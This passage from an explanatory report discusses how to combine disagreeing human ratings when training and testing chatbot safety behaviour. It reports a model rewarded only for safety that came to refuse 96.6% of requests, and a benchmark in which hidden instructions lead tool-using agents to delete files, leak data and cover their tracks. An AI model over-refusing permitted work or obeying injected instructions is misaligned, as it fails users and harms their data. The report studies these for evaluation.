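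Suppose that, in the running example, the three raters who chose rung 4 are crisis clinicians and the other seven are not. The average of all ten ratings is 2.3, which rounds to rung 2. A jury with half its seats reserved for clinicians would average about 2.8, which rounds to rung 3, even though the individual ratings are the same.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's own raters would have supplied. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Their model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

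The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but whether the new decisions were better depends on how well the moderators chose. A developer could just as easily fill a jury with lenient raters. Using majority votes is also a choice of jury, since it gives the decision to whoever happened to sign up for the rating work.

### How training can favor a middle reply

Chatbot developers often use judgments of whole replies to build a reward model, a program that scores replies, and then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Suppose two groups of raters, equal in size, score three possible replies from 0 to 10.

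| Reply | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers the medicine question and mentions support | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B: gives a vague answer and general sympathy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: withholds the risky part and directs the user to crisis help | 1 | 9 | 5 |

If raters would send only replies they score 7 or higher, nobody would send B. But B has the highest average, so a chatbot trained on the averages would learn to write replies like B every time.

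Developers can ask raters which of two replies is better instead of asking for scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, given enough comparisons between random pairs, the standard training method ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. Here, a reply's Borda count amounts to the average share of comparisons it wins. A, B and C would tie, because each wins half its comparisons.

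A developer can easily break the tie by accident by adding a slightly worse version of B. B beats that version every time and still wins half its other comparisons, so B ranks first even though nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. A developer who collects candidate replies from a chatbot that already tends to be vague could therefore end up rewarding vagueness.

Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the few who need the grant. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme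 preferences.

Raters can also gain by lying. Suppose the ten raters each prefer rungs closer to their own choice, and the developer pools their comparisons. Rung 2 wins 66% of its comparisons and rung 1 wins 62.5%. If one of the raters who want rung 1 falsely ranks rung 2 last, rung 2 drops to 60% and rung 1 takes first place. The median is harder to manipulate, because a rater who wants rung 1 is already below the median and can't lower it by claiming to want rung 0.

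### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative gives each reply a distribution of scores. In one version, the model predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply. When raters prefer reply a to reply b, the loss is:

loss = −log Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²))

Φ uses the normal distribution to turn its input into a probability. If reply a's average score is 1 point higher than the other reply's and both standard deviations are 0.5, reply a has a 92% chance of winning the comparison. If both are 2, the chance is only 64%. The model therefore assigns large standard deviations to replies that people judge inconsistently.

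The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies. Raters were asked which reply was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half, but the training data didn't record which question each rater had answered. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, the researchers measured how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

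| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained only on harm comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, trained on both kinds | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, judged by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, judged by a very low score in its range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model performed worse than the standard one until the researchers judged each reply by the first percentile of its predicted scores, a pessimistic estimate. The improvement came from using this estimate, not from predicting a distribution by itself. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

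The same penalty on disagreement could backfire when the user is distressed. It would favor reply B over A and C, because B is the only one that no rater scores very low. The penalty protects against replies that some raters consider dangerous, but it also rewards bland replies that no rater considers good.

### When a middle reply is a fair compromise

A middle reply is a reasonable compromise if people on both sides find it acceptable and it does some good by each side's standard. Asking users directly about their safety (rung 2) may qualify. A rater who wanted only a helpline number might find the question slightly intrusive, and a rater who wanted to withhold details might be satisfied that the chatbot had checked. Reply B doesn't qualify because it is too vague to help either a user with an ordinary medical question or one in danger.

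Developers can't tell these cases apart by averaging the ratings, but they could ask raters to mark every response they would accept as well as the one they prefer. Suppose the raters who prefer rung 4 would also accept rung 3, and everyone else would also accept the rungs directly above and below their choice. Rung 2 would then be acceptable to seven of the ten, more than any other rung. The three who prefer rung 4 would still think rung 2 leaves someone in danger, so wide acceptance doesn't prove that it is safe.

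Safe completions, in which the model answers only the safe part of a request, are designed as a middle reply. According to OpenAI, the model may also answer in general terms to avoid unsafe detail. In the running example, the chatbot could explain that the medicine's safety depends on other drugs and health conditions, and suggest asking a pharmacist, without discussing dangerous amounts. This works if the user can act on the information given, but it works badly if a parent urgently needs to know whether a child has taken too much.

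In August 2025 the company reported that GPT-5, which it trained with this method, gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figure doesn't show how much safe completions contributed.

### Grades and thresholds for contested cases

Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, labels messages and replies as safe, unsafe or "controversial" (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). Content is controversial if its safety depends on the context or may differ between applications. Developers can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

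The team based the "controversial" grade on disagreement between models, not between people. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labeled the other half of the data, and the team marked an example as controversial if the pair's labels conflicted. The paper contradicts itself about which mix makes a model stricter, but the method only requires the two to differ. A message that deeply divides people would not get the grade if both models gave it the same label.

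The two modes still help match different policies. On ToxicChat, a test with lenient labels, the three-grade version had an F1 score of 80.9 in loose mode and 66.2 in strict mode, compared with 71.1 for a yes-or-no version without the extra grade. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, the three-grade version scored 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode, compared with 86.1 for the yes-or-no version. On both tests, choosing the wrong mode gave worse results than using the yes-or-no version.

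The same team tested a training target that penalizes only under-response. They trained a small chatbot, rewarding it whenever the guardrail Qwen3Guard classified its output as safe, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When they also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and another guardrail classified 98.1% of its replies as safe, up from 64.7% before training. Under the quantile rule, rewarding only safety sets the penalty for over-response to zero, so the strongest response is always best.

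Changing a threshold is easier than retraining a model. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was adjusting the thresholds at which its filters act. It also blocks more for minors and for people who aren't logged in. If a system predicts how raters would split, each of these settings could use the same predictions but weigh missed harm against unnecessary blocking differently.

### Asking the user and bringing in a person

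When raters disagree because they don't know enough about the user, the chatbot can ask a question. If the user in the running example replies that they are breastfeeding and worried about the baby, most raters might settle on rung 1. If the user describes a plan to take the whole bottle, most might choose rung 4. Asking supplies the missing fact, which no aggregation rule can do. But it doesn't help if the user hides the truth or closes the chat, and it can't settle a disagreement about values.

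Developers can also send contested cases to a human, as Davani and colleagues suggest for posts with divided votes, but this is hard to do at the scale of a chatbot. If a tenth of the million or more people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week had one contested conversation, and each review took ten minutes, OpenAI would need more than 400 full-time reviewers.

Human review is not a neutral way to settle a disagreement about a private conversation either, because it is itself rung 4. The four raters who wanted rung 1 would consider it a severe over-response. On a social network, where the post is already public, the same review intrudes much less on the user's privacy.

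### Who chooses the rule

The developer usually chooses the aggregation rule, often by accepting the software's default. Gordon and colleagues argue for making this choice openly. Publishing the rule, the makeup of the panel and the cost ratio would at least let outsiders see how other choices would change the outcome.

A single policy for everyone is easier to explain and check. Two users who send the same message get the same response, and nobody can avoid a safeguard by claiming to live somewhere else. This makes most sense when a mistake would harm other people, since someone planning violence shouldn't get to choose how cautious the system is. But a single policy imposes one group's judgment on everyone, and that group is probably the developer's staff and the raters they hired.

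Local policies can reflect different laws, services and customs. Davani and colleagues suggest that a global platform could train one model with a separate output for each rater and adjust which outputs count in each place. Some local variation is uncontroversial, such as OpenAI directing people to 988 in the United States and to Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Varying the severity grades is harder to justify. Countries rank harms differently, but Jiang and colleagues found only weak groupings among them. Averaging ratings within a country can also override a minority's views, just as global averaging can.

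The third option is to let users decide. An adult who finds questions about suicide intrusive could ask for fewer of them, and a mistake would mostly harm that person. But people may switch off a safeguard when they need it most. Trusted Contact partly addresses this because the user decides in advance, probably in a calmer moment, whether someone should hear about a crisis. A developer could do the same for other settings by letting users strengthen a safeguard immediately but making them wait a few days before weakening it.

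Companies already combine these approaches. OpenAI used to specify one ideal behavior for all users, then began adding protections for those it knew to be under 18. A system could set a fixed minimum for threats to others and for children, refer users to local crisis services, and give adults some choice above that minimum. This seems easier to defend than any of the three approaches alone. The running example would still be difficult, because the user is probably an adult and endangers nobody else, but may be in no state to choose.

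## Testing a graded system when the raters disagree

Developers usually test a finished system by combining the ratings of each case into one reference label and counting how often the system matches it. When raters disagree, this score can differ greatly from how often people would agree with the system.

Suppose a test has 100 cases. All raters agree on 80 of them and split 60–40 on the other 20. If only the majority answer counts as correct, a system that always matches the majority scores 100%, and a system that matches it on the 80 clear cases but sides with the minority on the rest scores 80%. A randomly chosen rater would agree with the first system on 92 cases on average and with the second on 88. The systems therefore differ by 20 points when scored against the majority, but by only 4 points in average agreement with a rater.

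A single label causes little trouble when raters are checking a plain fact, such as whether a reply contains a crisis line number. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat disagreement about such facts as noise. They argue that when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, their disagreement is information that developers should keep.

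Some researchers leave out cases that raters disagree on, which can make a system look safer than it is. In Kim and colleagues' study of disability harms, the harm rate was 17.5% on the replies the raters agreed on and 23.6% after adjudication.

### Rankings that depend on the aggregation rule

Suppose three raters judge 100 replies from each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that all three raters call unsafe | 10 | 6 |
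| Replies that only one rater calls unsafe | 5 | 20 |
| Unsafe by majority | **10** | **6** |
| Unsafe if any rater says so | **15** | **26** |
| Share of all ratings that are "unsafe" | 11.7% | 12.7% |

By majority vote, B is safer. If one rater's objection is enough, A is safer. Counting every rating equally makes them almost level.

Which rule is better depends on why one rater flags a reply that the other two pass. If each rater wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, we would expect about five lone flags for each model. That would account for all of A's lone flags but leave about 15 of B's 20 unexplained. B may write more borderline replies, or it may do a kind of harm that only one of the three raters can recognize, but the majority rule discards all 20 flags in either case.

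The sample is also small. With 100 replies per model, chance alone could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 10 and 6.

### Disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to separate slips from lasting opinions before scoring a classifier. They define a rater's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. Their method has four steps:

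1. Estimate how often raters give something other than their primary label.
2. Use that rate to estimate how the primary labels for each item are split.
3. Draw a new set of labels, about ten per item, from the estimated split.
4. Score the classifier against those labels with any ordinary measure.

The first step uses repeat ratings. If raters contradict themselves on a share r of repeats, and there are two possible labels, the chance p that any one rating is a slip is:

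p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The second step removes the slips from the observed split:

adjusted share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

Negative results are set to zero. In the paper's example, six of ten raters call a comment toxic. Raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on similarly divided comments, so p is 0.176 and the correction changes the 60–40 split to about 65–35. The correction widens the split because slips tend to make it more even.

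The researchers applied this to 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had collected to help train toxicity classifiers. A popular type of classifier at the time had an AUC of 0.973 against the combined labels but only 0.726 against the estimated primary labels. (The paper's abstract gives the drop as 0.95 to 0.73, but there 0.73 is the score of an imaginary classifier that always matches the majority.)

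The imaginary classifier's score of 0.734 is hardly better than the real one's 0.726, so further work on matching the majority would have gained almost nothing with actual people. The imaginary classifier would also have caught only 49% of the individual "toxic" opinions, because the majority had outvoted the people who held the rest. The real classifier is long out of date, but a better model wouldn't raise this ceiling, because it comes from the raters' disagreement.

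The ceiling depends on the estimate of slips. It was 0.697 with no correction for them, and rose to 0.806 when the researchers inferred slips from patterns across raters instead of from repeat ratings. They also tested the correction on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, taking each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUC.

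The method has a serious weakness for safety work. If the slip rate is 10%, the method discards a single dissenting vote out of ten, whether it came from a careless click or from the only rater who recognized the danger. The formula for more than two labels also assumes that a slip is equally likely to produce any other label, but on the five-rung ladder, someone who usually chooses rung 2 is more likely to slip to rung 3 than to rung 4.

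Gordon, Zhou and colleagues argued that predicting how raters split isn't enough. A system that correctly predicts a 60–40 split must still choose one action, and at least 40% of the raters will object to it. A graded system therefore needs separate tests for its predictions and its actions. Members of the same team later developed jury learning, which predicts individual raters' answers. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* cites the method, though its competition asked for predictions of the split itself.

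### More cases or more raters

A fixed budget can pay for more cases or for more raters per case. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a chatbot's average harm grade, and the same K raters grade all N cases. The variance of the estimate is:

case variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

The middle term comes from differences in rater harshness, and adding cases does not reduce it. The table shows the standard error for 1,000 ratings if the three variances are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4.

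| Cases | Raters per case | Same raters throughout | New raters for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

More cases are always better if each case gets new raters, but if the same five people rate every case, five is too few because they may all happen to be harsh. Their harshness largely cancels out when comparing two chatbots that they both graded. Ford and colleagues lost this advantage when different people rated the older and newer models.

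Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied the trade-off using real human ratings. They resampled the ratings once to create a reference and again to create a model A. Model B was like A except that they altered 30% of its responses at random. They then looked for the fewest ratings a statistical test needed to tell the two models apart.

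An earlier study by the same team treated each case's ratings as independent of every other case's. It found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough if each case had more than ten ratings. The new study also tracked who gave each rating, which usually raised the number of ratings needed.

| Dataset and measure | Ignoring who rated what | Keeping track of raters |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, error in the split of ratings | 1,000 ratings, 40 per conversation | 1,000 ratings, 100 per conversation |
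| DICES, match with the most common label | 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation | 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments, error in the split | 500 ratings, 9 per comment | 1,000 ratings, 20 per comment |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments, match with the most common label | 500 ratings, 1 per comment | 2,500 ratings, 1 per comment |

The choice of measure mattered even more when the models were harder to tell apart. With 20% of B's responses altered, 2,500 DICES ratings were enough to detect the difference when the measure was the error in the split, but even 50,000 were too few when it was the match with the most common label.

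Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per case than the usual three to five. That is sensible for measuring how people are divided, but their simulation makes a small number of cases look more adequate than it is. A thousand ratings at 100 per conversation cover only ten conversations. Ten were enough in the simulation because B's faults were scattered at random over everything it did. A real chatbot might fail only when a distressed user asks about a medicine, and ten conversations might not include such a request. The larger panels for Kumar and colleagues' comments are also partly artificial, because only five people had rated each comment and the simulation reused their answers.

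A developer could instead divide the budget. A few raters could grade a wide range of cases, and a larger panel could then grade the cases near a response threshold.

### AI models as judges

Human ratings are expensive, so many developers use a language model as the judge and check it against a small set of human labels. The check is hard to interpret when the humans disagree with each other.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots give in to users who are wrong, and whether they respond to users' feelings without becoming cold. An AI judge scores each ten-turn conversation from 1 (pass) to 4 on both qualities. When three people scored a sample, pairs of raters gave the same score only 53 to 55% of the time, but were within one point 92 to 95% of the time.

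But a score of 2 already counts as a failure, so two raters whose scores differ by one point may disagree about whether the chatbot passed.

Quadratically weighted kappa between people was about 0.60 for both giving in and responding to feelings. Between the AI judge and the people's median score, it was 0.75 for giving in and 0.70 for responding to feelings. The second comparison favors the judge, because a median of three scores is more stable than one person's score. If two people's scores correlate at 0.60, either person's will correlate at about 0.70 with the average of three others. The judge was therefore about as good as one more human rater. A second sample, in which one person supplied the labels, supports this: the judge's kappa was 0.63 and 0.66.

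*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to grade harm in simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 5. The paper describes the judge's agreement with human annotators as strong. Raw agreement was 78 to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. The gap probably arose because one answer was much more common than the other.

This judge's errors can also accumulate, because the simulated client keeps changing its approach until the judge gives a 2 or higher, for up to five rounds. If the judge wrongly failed 10% of harmless conversations, independently each time, five rounds would produce at least one false failure 41% of the time. The reported failure rates for eight chatbots ranged from 91% to almost 100%, and some of those failures may be the judge's mistakes.

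### Judges that agree and are wrong

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) presents a severity scale for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars. In the test, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and the scale grades what the agent then does from 0 (no harm) to 6. Permanently deleting the user's own file is a 3, sending data to an outsider is a 4, and giving someone ongoing access is a 5. Level 6 is for a chain of increasingly harmful actions, such as sending data out and then deleting the evidence.

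A program assigned the reference grades from the agents' logs. Three AI judges from different companies read plain descriptions of 188 of the same episodes. Their alpha was 0.91, and they matched the program on 86 to 97% of episodes. But all three gave a 4 to every episode that the program had graded 6.

Three such episodes are weak evidence of a general blind spot, but they do show how little we can learn from alpha about rare grades. The program had graded 173 of the 188 episodes either 0 or 4, so the judges could score well by telling harmless episodes from leaks. The judges agreed perfectly with each other on the three worst episodes, which if anything raised their alpha.

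The judges may have all made the same error because their instructions told them to score "the single worst outcome", even though level 6 is about a sequence. The program's grades may also be wrong. By the scale's own table, sending data out is a 4 and deleting an email is a 3, so the second step in the example is milder than the first. We can't tell from the judges' agreement with each other whether they or the program are right.

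Raters can also agree on a poor answer. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that classified television programs by violence. The researchers worked so hard to get agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would have accepted.

To catch errors that all the judges share, a developer can plant cases with a known answer at every level, especially the top one, and have people check a sample of the cases where the judges agree.

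Running the same AI judge more than once is also worthwhile. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents that AI judges can give inconsistent ratings when rerun. Changing the judge can matter even more. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older test, one AI judge flagged 93 answers for giving in to the user and another flagged 40 of the same answers.

### Validating a judge when several ratings are defensible

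On most rating forms, raters have to pick one answer even when they think two are equally reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead developers to choose the wrong AI judge.

Suppose that of 100 replies, 60 are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and 40 could reasonably be called either. When forced to choose, the human raters call all 40 safe. Judge X also calls them safe but gets 6 of the clear replies wrong. Judge Y gets every clear reply right but calls the other 40 unsafe. X matches the human labels on 94 replies and Y on 60, so the usual test favors X, even though the raters would consider all of Y's answers reasonable.

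Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. When a rater must choose one answer, they model that choice as depending on what the rater considers reasonable, slips of attention, and how the rater picks among several reasonable answers. How raters pick can change what a system does. Suppose 30% of raters accept only "unsafe," 50% accept only "safe" and 20% accept both. If that 20% splits evenly when forced to choose, 40% of the forced answers will be "unsafe," although half of the raters would accept that label. A filter that blocks replies at a cutoff of 50% "unsafe" would therefore allow the reply if it used the forced answers, but block it if it used the response sets. The researchers stress that the cutoff is a policy choice.

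They also recommend evaluating the judge according to its intended use. For a filter, this means measuring how often the judge makes the same block-or-allow decision as people at the chosen cutoff. For an estimate of how common harm is, it means checking whether the judge's total is too high or too low. A judge that makes many errors in both directions could be a poor filter but still give an accurate total, because the errors can cancel out.

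The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The paper also uses response sets to measure performance, so a developer who only wants to reproduce people's forced choices would have no reason to switch.

If raters gave response sets for the running example, rung 2 would be a clear error only if almost no one accepted it. But raters may avoid a hard decision by marking too many rungs, and a system can hardly fail a test in which every response is acceptable. Also asking raters which rung they prefer guards against this.

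Developers who have only forced-choice labels can still compare the judge with each rater separately, as Bentley and colleagues did.

### What a sound report contains

Two imaginary chatbots are tested on 200 conversations. The raters all chose the same rung for 160 of these and disagreed about the other 40. The reference is the median rating unless otherwise noted in the table.

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
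|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference, all 200 conversations | 84% | 84% |
| Matched it on the 160 agreed conversations | 95% | 90% |
| Matched it on the 40 contested conversations | 40% | 60% |
| Under-response | 3% | 12% |
| Over-response | 13% | 4% |
| Under-response if the most severe rating is the reference | 9% | 24% |
| Brought in a human when the reference was rung 4 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

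Chatbot Y misses half of the emergencies, and chatbot X often does more than the raters wanted. A company that read only the top line of the table could conclude that it doesn't matter which one it uses.

Evaluators should interpret scores for agreed and contested cases separately. A mistake on an agreed case is hard to defend, but a mismatch on a contested case may only mean that the chatbot chose the same rung as a minority of raters. The report should therefore also give the share of raters who chose the same rung as the chatbot.

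Separate rates for under-response and over-response matter because a change that lowers one often raises the other, and a test that measured only the first would miss the increase. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told chatbots to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of giving in to users fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its rate of failing to respond properly to their feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

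Recording how far each response missed is also useful. In a test of a defense for AI agents, Owiredu-Ashley found that the share of successful attacks fell from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three out of 50. Those counts are too small to show that the defense made bad outcomes worse, but the success rate alone would not have shown the increase at all.

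The table should also show how many raters chose each rung in each conversation, and how often raters agreed at each point where the response changes. If a second rater agreed only half the time when the first judged that a conversation needed a human, "9 of 10" would look much less reliable, because another panel might have picked ten different conversations.

Publishing the individual ratings would let outsiders apply other rules for combining them. Each rating should carry an anonymous code for the person who gave it. Pandita and colleagues found that public datasets often leave these codes out, so readers can't tell whether ten harsh ratings came from ten people or from one person.

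### Can anyone act on such a report?

A company deciding whether to release a chatbot, or a regulator deciding whether it passes, will find a table with seven rows harder to use than one score. The developer can also quote whichever row is most flattering. Reporting results under several aggregation rules creates the same problem, since someone who wants to release model B can quote the majority result even if another rule favors model A.

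Choosing one main measure and a pass mark before the test removes most of that freedom. The other figures then show whether a different choice would change the decision. Often it won't, and the report can say so in a sentence.

When the decision depends on how the ratings are combined, reporting a single score leaves the decision to whoever picked the aggregation rule. A fuller report can narrow the argument to a question people can discuss, such as how much a lone objection should count. In the example of models A and B, suppose a reply that all three raters call unsafe counts as 1 and a reply that only one rater calls unsafe counts as w. A's total is 10 + 5w and B's is 6 + 20w, so they are equal when w is about 0.27. Anyone who thinks w should be higher than that should choose A, and anyone who thinks it should be lower should choose B.
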